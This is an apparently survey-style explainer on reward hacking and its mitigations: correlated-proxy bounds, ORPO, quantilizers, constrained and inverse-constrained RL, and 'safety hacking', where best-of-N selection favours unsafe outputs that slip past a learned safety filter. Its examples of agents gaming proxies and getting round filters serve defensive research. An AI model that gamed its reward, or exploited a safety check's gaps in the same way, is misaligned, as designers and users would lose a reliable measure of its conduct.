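A correlated proxy, in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, is one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive in the situations that the reference policy meets. Liu, Sun and Zheng, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the set R to be every reward whose correlation with the proxy is exactly r. Their policy maximises its return under the worst of these. They find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the true reward into two parts gives the same answer more directly:

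1. Rescale the proxy P and the true reward T so that, under the reference policy, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Write the true reward as T = rP + √(1 − r²) × E. The error E also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with P under the reference policy.
3. Let g be the average of P under the new policy, which is the gain in proxy reward, and let e be the average of E. The gain in true reward is then rg + √(1 − r²) × e.
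4. Find the lowest possible e. The opponent makes E negative wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy, so the answer depends on how far apart their occupancy measures are.

The chi-squared divergence measures this distance:

χ² = the sum over s and a of d_ref(s, a) × (d_new(s, a) ÷ d_ref(s, a) − 1)²

The chi-squared divergence heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy spends 1 per cent of its time in a state and the new policy spends 10 per cent there, that state adds 0.81 to the divergence. If the new policy spends 50 per cent there, it adds about 24.

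The opponent can't exploit the whole distance. Some of it, g², comes from the new policy seeking out high proxy reward, and E is uncorrelated with the proxy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives −√(χ² − g²) as the lowest value of e, so

gain in true reward ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

in units of the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy.

If the correlation is 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.5 and a χ² of 0.5 then has a guaranteed gain of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Another policy has a proxy gain of 1.0 but a χ² of 3. Its bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.41, or about −0.05, so it may be worse than the reference policy. It would need a χ² below 2.78 to have a positive guarantee at the same proxy gain.

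This distance can matter a lot even when the proxy is very accurate on average. In the earlier example of a rare error, the office robot's reference policy spent 1 per cent of the time with dirt hidden under the rug, and the correlation was 0.98.

| New policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean properly in four minutes | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Hide the dirt | 0.61 | 80 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

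An agent that maximised the bound would prefer faster cleaning. If the agent hides the dirt, the bound equals the actual loss, because the sensor's real error is the worst that the correlation allows.

### How ORPO uses the same idea

Laidlaw and colleagues had already derived a bound of this kind and built a training method on it, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). In the same units, their bound is

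gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

For the two policies above with a correlation of 0.8, this gives 0.095 and −0.049. Liu and colleagues' bound is never lower than this one, because it is the exact worst case. Both bounds are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so they certify the same policies as better than the reference policy, although they may rank those policies differently.

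ORPO maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). Nobody can calculate χ² directly in a large problem, so a second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the reference policy's states and actions from the new policy's. Its output is used to estimate d_new ÷ d_ref. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, with an extra penalty on states and actions where this ratio is high.

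Laidlaw and colleagues compared ORPO with the KL penalty that language-model developers commonly use. That penalty compares the probabilities of actions but not the states they lead to. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

| Setting | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
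| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The glucose simulation shows why occupancy matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. A language model that writes a single answer is an exception, because its divergence in action probabilities equals its divergence in occupancy. The only remaining choice is then between chi-squared and KL, and the difference in their results is within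 the variation between training runs.

In traffic control, ORPO closed 84 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only 11 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which designers usually can't do.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues' method, Max-Min, trains policies on their own bound. They used it in the same five settings and trained ORPO for comparison. In the next table, "worst case" is the lowest score under any reward with the assumed correlation, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0. It leaves out runs that reached situations the reference policy never met.

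| Setting | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
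| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-Min had the better worst case in all five settings, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of them. This is expected of a worst-case method, since the true reward in these simulations is one member of the set and seldom the worst one.

Some of Max-Min's advantage comes from a better-trained discriminator. Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the same improved discriminator in four settings. Its true reward nearly matched Max-Min's in the pandemic simulation (−11.06) and the glucose simulation (−48.3). Its true reward got worse in traffic control and the gridworld, although its worst case in the gridworld (−1.09) was better than Max-Min's.

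Every worst-case score in the table is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of these policies is better than the reference policy, although most of them were better under the true reward. Training also fell short of its objective, since copying the reference policy would score 0 and Max-Min's traffic policy scored −268. Errors in the estimated ratios may be partly responsible.

A smaller set of rewards allows stronger guarantees. In a second method, Linear Max-Min, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The opponent can change only the weights, and designers can see from its choices on which features the policy is vulnerable. In traffic control, the opponent usually gave the largest weight to the distance between cars.

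Linear Max-Min reached worst-case scores of 0.20 in traffic control and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation, so it guaranteed an improvement within this smaller set. But the guarantee depended on the proxy's features, which left out something the designers cared about in each simulation, commuting time in the first and political cost in the second. When Liu and colleagues let the opponent use the features of the true reward, which included these, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

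### Quantilizers and unknown costs

The same reasoning can protect against costs that nobody has specified. Jessica Taylor prepared an early proposal of this kind, the quantilizer, for a 2016 workshop while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

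A quantilizer starts with a reference distribution over actions, such as the trading plans that people normally use. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and chooses at random from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

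expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the reference distribution

Suppose one ordinary trading plan in 10,000 would crash the market. An agent that takes the most profitable plan might choose that one. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10 per cent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, even though its designers never specified a penalty for crashes. Best-of-n sampling from a language model has a similar property, because no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

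A quantilizer solves a special case of the joint problem, with a fixed reward and a large set of costs. Let C contain every non-negative cost whose average under the reference distribution is at most 1, and let the limit be 1/q. A policy stays within the limit for all these costs only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. A quantilizer maximises proxy reward under that rule by putting as much probability as it can on the actions with the highest proxy reward.

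A quantilizer also shows how the guarantee of Liu and colleagues changes as selection gets stricter. Choosing from the top fraction q gives a χ² of 1/q − 1. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.8, the results are:

| Share of actions kept | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 9 | −0.06 |
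| 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −3.62 |

The proxy gain keeps rising while the guarantee rises, peaks and falls. The guarantee's curve resembles those that Gao and colleagues measured for true reward, but the guarantee is a worst case, so the actual gain may be higher.

Taylor's bound guarantees little if the reference distribution is itself risky. If one ordinary plan in 20 would cause a crash, an agent choosing from the top 5 per cent may cause one every time. The bound also weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes each step separately. With q at 10 per cent, a sequence of ten steps can become ten billion times as likely as under the reference distribution, so the agent should choose among whole plans where possible. The bound also requires a cost function that is never negative. If harms and benefits in the reference distribution cancel out on average, the selected actions could still be mostly harmful.

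### Assumptions behind the guarantees

All these guarantees require the truth to lie in the chosen set. For correlated rewards, this requires knowing r, because the set contains every reward with correlation r. Liu and colleagues say that neither their method nor ORPO has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown.

The choice of r matters a great deal. Max-Min, trained with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of four simulations, beat the reference policy on true reward in only 13 of the 36 cases. In traffic control, values of 0.3 and 0.4 gave about −750 and −733, but every other value did worse than the reference policy's −1,004. Designers can't simply pick the r with the best worst-case score. For any fixed policy with a positive proxy gain, assuming a higher correlation raises the score, so the comparison favours optimistic assumptions.

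Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour that people have labelled with true rewards, and then using the lower end of the confidence interval. If 100 independent examples show a correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. At 0.72, the guarantee for the policy with a proxy gain of 0.5 falls from 0.1 to about 0.01. They also suggest minimising regret, which means choosing the policy that falls least short of the best worst-case score across all plausible values of r, but they have not yet tested this.

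The guarantees also require coverage, meaning that the new policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does. If the office robot's reference policy never hides dirt, the correlation doesn't limit how low the opponent can set the reward for hiding it, and χ² becomes infinite if the new policy does so. In theory this stops the agent from hiding dirt under the rug, but in practice the agent relies on a discriminator that may not detect the problem.

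In traffic control, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in situations that the reference policy never reached. Better discriminator training halved this share, and Max-Min reduced it to zero. No such situations were found in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but Liu and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have been unable to detect them. According to their theorem, the error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it can take 16 times as many samples.

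Designers can improve coverage by using a more varied reference policy, but a policy that beats it may still be poor, because a robot that tries everything will sometimes hide dirt and break vases. A careful reference policy sets a higher standard but leaves the agent less room to find something better. Even good coverage in training may not last, because a change in the environment can lead the same policy into situations that the reference policy never reached.

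## Can constraints prevent reward hacking?

Skalse and colleagues concluded that designers who optimise a simplified reward need a further safeguard, such as a restriction on the available policies. A cost limit is one such restriction, but researchers disagree about whether it excludes the policies it should.

An arbitrary cost limit does not prevent reward hacking. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. The set of policies within a cost limit contains one whenever some policy stays strictly below the limit, so a proxy that was hackable without the limit is still hackable within it. With a limit on broken vases, for example, the office robot can still hide dirt under the rug.

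### The argument that constraints only move the problem

Ray and colleagues considered the objection that constraints only move the problem into the cost function. The objection assumes that a constraint limits only what its cost function counts, that the people who specify this function can leave things out of it just as they do with rewards, and that an agent with a faulty reward will tend to find any rewarded behaviour the cost function misses.

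The first premise is true by definition. Ray and colleagues answered the second by proposing to learn costs from human data, which they presented as a straightforward technical point. They labelled their other replies as conjectures. One was the conjecture about transfer between tasks. The others were that separating "do" from "don't" makes safety requirements easier to learn, and that agents will meet those requirements more reliably. They reasoned that algorithms usually need less data when they exploit a problem's known structure. Their experiments couldn't test the conjectures about learning and transfer, because Safety Gym supplies ready-made cost functions.

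None of these replies answers the third premise. It therefore helps to look first at a case in which the cost function omits nothing.

### A cost that closes the gap exactly

Osei (2026) built such a case in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid that contains four units of dirt and a disposal bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of floor cells that a sensor registers as clean, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of units delivered to the bin, which can reach 4.

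The robot can fool the sensor by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered all the dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward. A policy that did not fool the sensor averaged 23.9 and 3.6, so the two were nearly indistinguishable by proxy reward.

Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt has one of four possible fates:

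| Fate of a unit of dirt | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the gain in proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for the totals of any episode under any policy.

Osei trained two agents on one fixed layout. The first received only the proxy reward, and the second also paid a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost. (Both received extra hints that pointed them towards the dirt and the bin.)

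| Result in the final test | Proxy only | Proxy with cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| Gain in proxy reward | 2 | 3 |
| True reward | 0 | 2 |
| Cost | 2 | 1 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The identity holds for both agents, but two details seem inconsistent. The first agent started at 20 and gained 2, so its final proxy reward should be 22, not 23. Osei also describes the second agent as free of both exploits, yet it has a cost of 1. Since it never covered any dirt, that cost must come from dirt it was still carrying at the end. It may have run out of time, which this cost function counts the same way as cheating.

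The true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the cost, so a penalty of exactly 1 would turn the proxy total into the true total. This explains why the penalty helps. It also supports the critics, because the cost function supplies the specification that the proxy lacked, and anyone who could write it could have written the true reward instead.

Splitting the specification can still be useful if one part is easier to measure than the whole. In a real office, it may be easier to detect a robot lifting a rug than to inspect every floor, whereas in this grid counting deliveries is as easy as counting covered dirt.

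Osei also proves that if designers could stop the cost from ever exceeding K, the true reward in every episode would be at least the gain in proxy reward minus K. With K at 0, the two rewards would agree for every remaining policy, so reward hacking would be impossible. Osei did not test such a cap, and a robot that does nothing would also satisfy it.

The guarantee depends on a complete list of exploits. If the robot could also push dirt under the door into the corridor, it would gain 1 in proxy reward without a penalty, and the identity would fail. Covering dirt earns 1 − 2 = −1 under the penalty, so training would favour pushing it into the corridor. Osei avoided this problem because the grid was Osei's own design, with every exploit known in advance.

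The second agent also had help besides the penalty. Random exploration easily finds the rug but rarely the whole sequence of collecting and delivering dirt, so Osei recorded 20 episodes of honest behaviour and drew half of each training batch from them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the first. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The experiment also used only one layout, so it doesn't show whether the result would carry over to others.

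### Do limits transfer between tasks?

Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on how well constraints and reward penalties transfer to new situations in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*. In their driving simulation, a car had to hold a target speed while following rules such as keeping its distance from other cars. They expressed the rules either as penalties in the reward or as constraints, then changed the situation without retuning either version.

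In one test, the car had to pull over to the side of the road. The penalties, tuned for the original task, were too strong for the new one, so the penalised car failed to pull over, while the constrained car succeeded. In another test, three vehicles blocked the road. The penalised car tried to get through them to keep up its speed, while the constrained car stopped.

For example, a penalty of 0.7 for a broken vase deters the office robot from taking a shortcut worth 0.66. If the designers double the reward for a clean room, the shortcut becomes worth 1.31 and the robot breaks the vase. A limit of zero broken vases forbids breaking the vase under both rewards.

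This result shows that a rule can transfer better as a limit than as a penalty. It only partly supports the conjecture by Ray and colleagues, who compared prohibitions with goals. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar argument about rewards learned from experts. A reward that penalises danger can teach an agent to avoid it, but the paper argues that safety must be modelled explicitly for the learned reward to transfer efficiently to new tasks.

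Lindner and colleagues also developed a way to learn a limit from feedback without classifying every option. Their algorithm requests feedback only on options that might be acceptable and would earn more reward than the best option already classified as safe. It needs more feedback when options lie close to the limit. The method assumes that the reward is known and correct, so it does not address a faulty proxy.

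### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Inverse constrained RL infers constraints from the behaviour of experts who obey them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a simple reward with a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more concisely than one complicated reward. Their method assumes that an expert chooses among the permitted courses of action with probabilities proportional to exp(β × return), where a larger β means the expert more consistently chooses those with high return. The method starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the expert's behaviour most probable.

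In this example, β is 1 and the office robot's expert has three options: hiding the dirt, with a sensor return of 9.0; cleaning properly in five minutes, with a return of 5.9; and cleaning in ten minutes, with a return of 3.5.

| Constraint | Probability of cleaning in five minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| No ten-minute cleaning | 4% |
| No hidden dirt | 92% |

An expert who always cleans in five minutes provides strong evidence that hiding dirt is forbidden, but almost none that slow cleaning is. This kind of inference is well suited to reward hacking, because the hack usually earns more proxy reward than the behaviour the designers want.

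Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to problems with too many states to check individually. They train a neural network to classify each state and action as permitted or forbidden, in a repeated cycle:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward under the current constraints.
2. Compare its behaviour with the expert's.
3. Adjust the classifier to permit what the expert does and forbid what only the trained policy does.

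One test of inferring constraints from an expert used a version of the boat race from "AI Safety Gridworlds". An ordinary agent shuttled back and forth over one tile, while the expert went round the track. The agent that inferred constraints learned to match the expert's performance without being told which exploit to avoid. An adapted imitation-learning method did equally well on this test.

The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned with a simulated four-legged robot, which had to stay out of part of its environment, to two other robots. One was a simple point robot with a different goal, and the other was a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only their own method produced expert-level performance. The alternatives also avoided violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraints.

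This supports the transfer conjecture more directly, because the prohibition remained useful when the robot's body and goal changed. However, the true constraint was a simple boundary in space. For the point robot, it also had to be relearned from position alone, because the two robots had little else in common.

The alternatives are too cautious, which is a general risk when learning constraints from an expert who performs only one task. The expert leaves many harmless things undone, and a learner can mistake them for forbidden ones. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) instead uses experts on several tasks who all respect the same constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on that approach. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules about the order of events and tests them in new,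 randomly generated environments.

Demonstrations also can't fully separate rewards from constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of the two can account for the same behaviour. A driver who takes a detour may be avoiding a closed road or may prefer the view. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and attribute any behaviour it doesn't explain to constraints. In the boat race, this assumption is harmless even though the known reward is faulty, because the learner treats the exploit as forbidden. But the classifier has seen only the exploits that its own policy tried during training, so it may wrongly permit a new one that a more capable agent finds later.

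### Limiting the proxy reward itself

Designers can also apply a constraint to the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that true reward often rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to stop each reward model's score at the turning point, which they call the proxy point. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

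When a reward combines several scores, developers usually add them together with fixed weights, and the agent may then raise the easy ones at the expense of the one that matters most. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained this way. Its scores for grounding, cost and redundancy improved, but it gave fewer exactly correct answers.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores. One compared the wording of the model's reply with that of a reference reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of other metrics of text quality and diversity as the true measure. This measure rose and then fell as either score increased. Because the scores were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the values at which the measure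 peaked for each score separately.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its original version while holding both scores at their proxy points. Lagrange multipliers adjust the weight on each score and can become negative if a score goes too high. The method produced better text than standard RL with weights chosen after ten trial runs, and it remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. Targets 10 per cent too low made quality level off early, and targets 10 per cent too high led to overoptimisation.

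A cap on the proxy limits how much reward an agent earns but not how it earns it. If the designers cap the office robot's sensor return at 5.9, the robot can wait four minutes and then hide the dirt. Its sensor return is the same as for proper cleaning, but its true return is zero. Staying close to an acceptable policy helps prevent this. Moskovitz and colleagues also maximised a weighted sum of the scores under caps, without making closeness the main objective, and this worked less well. They attribute the difference to unstable training.

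Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found this weakness with larger models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, they applied the constrained method to a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured true reward with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the true reward kept changing. They concluded that the proxy reward alone may not reveal when overoptimisation begins.

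Dai and colleagues therefore restrict what the model writes instead of how high it scores. Their method gives the lowest possible value to any token (a word or part of a word) that the reward model's training data doesn't support in that context. When answers contained only supported tokens, the reward model's ranking of two answers matched the true ranking 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for other answers. The method achieved the highest true reward with all three sizes of reward model they tested.

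This protects against errors on unfamiliar answers but not on familiar ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a small numerical example in which the proxy overrates an output that is already common. In that example, even a search limited to policies near the starting point reduced the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) also reports that, in its experiments, methods like ORPO often couldn't both avoid hacking and learn the optimal policy.

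*IR³* (2026) comes closer to Osei's approach. It divides a learned reward into a clean part and a part that encourages hacking. One of its methods maximises the clean part and limits the expected value of the hacking part, using a multiplier that rises whenever the limit is exceeded. Like Osei's cost function, this method depends on identifying the hacking part correctly.

These methods all need some information about the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their own method needs the true measure to find the proxy points. They reduced the computation required by searching for the right thresholds during a single training run, but the search still needed the true measure.

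### Which exploits a constraint can stop

A constraint can stop an exploit if designers have foreseen it and can measure it separately from the signal that the agent exploits. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, designers who know that an agent may stop cars on the ramp can limit how long any car stands still, which the simulator can measure directly. Before this exploit appeared with larger networks, designers would have had little reason to include such a limit.

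Demonstrations can reduce the need to foresee exploits. In the boat race, the expert's demonstrations ruled out an exploit without anyone having to describe it. The learner still has to observe the relevant behaviour, since a classifier given only a robot's position can't learn a rule about what the robot is carrying.

The need for a separate measurement is harder to avoid. A second dirt sensor would miss the dirt under the rug as the first did, but a record of the robot lifting the rug would reveal it. If a language model's reward model favours long answers, a developer can easily limit their length. False answers that persuade human judges are much harder to prevent, because a cost function trained on the same judges' opinions is likely to approve them too.

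## Can an agent exploit the constraint itself?

A safety test learned from examples is itself a proxy for the designers' real safety criterion. It mistakenly rejects some safe actions, so the agent loses opportunities. It also admits some unsafe actions, and the agent may choose one of these if it earns more reward than the other actions the test admits.

Unsafe actions often earn higher returns than safe ones, because designers mostly need limits where breaking them would increase the return. Suppose a learned test predicts which of the office robot's routes will break a vase, and it correctly passes 99 careful routes but also passes one harmful shortcut. A robot choosing at random among these 100 routes would take the shortcut about 1% of the time, but a robot choosing the route with the highest return would take it every time, because it is the fastest.

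### Contamination and amplification

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls this failure safety hacking, which means selecting an output that passes a learned safety test but violates the true safety criterion. The paper studies best-of-N sampling with a safety filter. A model writes N outputs, the filter discards every output whose learned safety score is below a threshold, and a reward model picks the best one left. If no outputs are left, the procedure returns nothing.

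The failure has two stages. In the first, contamination, the test admits some unsafe outputs. In the second, amplification, selection by reward makes those outputs more probable.

In the simplest case, a model has only two possible outputs, and both pass the test. The safe output appears 99 per cent of the time. The unsafe one appears 1 per cent of the time and always scores higher. The procedure returns the unsafe output if it appears at least once in the N draws, so the probability of safety hacking is 1 − 0.99^N.

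| Outputs drawn (N) | Probability of safety hacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

A more accurate test only means that the problem appears at a larger N. If the unsafe share is 0.1 per cent, the probability reaches 0.63 at N = 1,000. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it is enough for the reward model to overrate the unsafe output by a thousandth of a point. Wachi and colleagues prove that the average errors of both models can shrink towards zero while a large enough N still makes safety hacking almost certain.

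### Which outputs win as N grows

With more than two outputs, the result depends on how often safe and unsafe outputs get very high scores. For any score t, let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single output is safe, passes the test and has a learned reward above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for unsafe outputs that pass. For every choice of t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

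(1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N

This is the probability that at least one admitted unsafe output in a batch scores above t and no admitted safe output does. In the two-output case, a t between the two scores gives Ψ_A = 0 and Ψ_B = 0.01, which reproduces the formula above.

Safety hacking becomes certain in the limit if there are scores t_N for which

N × Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N × Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞

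N × Ψ is the expected number of such outputs in a batch. The condition therefore means that, as batches grow, more and more unsafe outputs score above some threshold, while almost no safe ones do. In statistical terms, the unsafe group has the heavier upper tail.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the condition with a simulation in which 39 per cent of outputs are safe and admitted, 1 per cent are unsafe and admitted, and the test correctly rejects the rest. The true reward is 0.8 for the admitted safe outputs and 0.2 for the admitted unsafe ones. The learned reward adds random errors to the true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

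A batch of 8,192 contains about 3,200 admitted outputs that are safe and only about 80 that are unsafe. The best safe output typically scores about 1.5, but the unsafe scores vary so much more that the best is typically about 2.6. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same error of 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32. A large N is therefore harmful only if the reward model's errors favour the unsafe group. Choosing at random among the admitted outputs kept the rate of safety hacking near its starting level.

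### The language-model experiment

Wachi and colleagues then tested a real pipeline on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, filtered them. The Beaver reward model ranked the answers that passed. Because true safety can't be observed directly, they used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project as a proxy.

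The share of selected answers that passed Llama Guard but were unsafe according to HarmBench rose from 9.1 per cent at N = 1 to 13.4 per cent at N = 256. Ranking the same answers with another reward model, Skywork, reduced the share to 6.8 per cent instead.

An unsafe answer can win because no safe answer passed the filter, or because it outscored the best safe one. Separating the two cases shows why the reward model decided the direction:

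| Selected answers at N = 256 | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with no safe answer available | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe, outscoring the best safe answer | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The first row is the same for both models because it depends only on the answers and the filter, so the difference in results comes entirely from how each model ranks the admitted answers. Among these, Beaver gave very high scores to unsafe answers more often than to safe ones, while Skywork did the opposite. Wachi and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, which trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, so little in its reward model's training would lower the score of a helpful answer to a harmful request.

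The effect with Beaver is moderate. The prompts were chosen to provoke harmful answers, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Some apparent cases may also be HarmBench's mistakes rather than Llama Guard's. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, the rate rose only from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent, but the pattern was the same. Cases with no safe answer available fell from 12.1 to 1.0 per cent, and cases in which an unsafe answer outscored a safe one rose from zero to 13.8 per cent. Skywork's favourable result may not hold for larger N, because a few unsafe answers with extreme scores could reverse it.

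Robots can fail in a similar way. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. They predicted the results with a physics simulator that they had deliberately made inaccurate, for example by adding errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. They then discarded every proposal with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. The chosen movement was unsafe in 95 decisions with five proposals and in 161 with 75. No rule based on the simulator's predictions could have caught these errors.

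More proposals still helped overall. Khattar and colleagues found that, with safety and progress weighted equally in the score, going from one proposal to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent, averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5 per cent. A larger search can avoid more of the dangers that the simulator predicts and still run into more of those it misses. The balance varied between tasks, and in one group, which required the robot to stay clear of people, violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent between 30 and 75 proposals.

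### Staying near the admitted outputs

Designers can limit amplification by limiting how far selection departs from the outputs that the test admits. Let κ be the unsafe share of those outputs, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the final policy from their distribution. Wachi and colleagues prove that

|probability of an unsafe output − κ| ≤ √(χ² × κ × (1 − κ))

N doesn't appear in this bound, so it holds however many outputs the procedure draws. If κ is 1 per cent, the bound gives:

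| χ² | Highest possible probability of an unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 9 | 31% |
| 99 | 100% |

In the two-output example, a policy that always returns the unsafe output has a χ² of exactly 99, so the last row can't be improved.

To keep χ² small, Wachi and colleagues adapt a method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). It samples from the admitted outputs, with higher probabilities for higher scores, instead of always taking the top score. It also subtracts a chi-squared penalty from the expected reward. In the simulation, this kept the safety-hacking rate between 0.015 and 0.024 for every N up to 8,192. With a penalty one fiftieth as strong, the rate at the largest N was 0.15.

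This approach doesn't reduce contamination. If a fifth of the admitted outputs are unsafe, a policy that copies their distribution is unsafe a fifth of the time. The bound also restricts good reward models as well as bad ones, because staying close to the admitted outputs prevents a good model from steering the policy away from the unsafe ones. With Skywork at N = 256, the penalised method selected unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for taking the top-scoring answer. Designers therefore need a better safety test, and they should check how their reward model ranks the unsafe outputs that get through.

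### Does the result carry over to training?

Wachi and colleagues study a single round of selection from a fixed model, so they don't show that safety hacking occurs in RL training, where the policy changes in response to its scores. Their chi-squared bound applies to a trained policy if the policy produces only admitted outputs and its divergence is known, but their theorem about large N doesn't apply directly.

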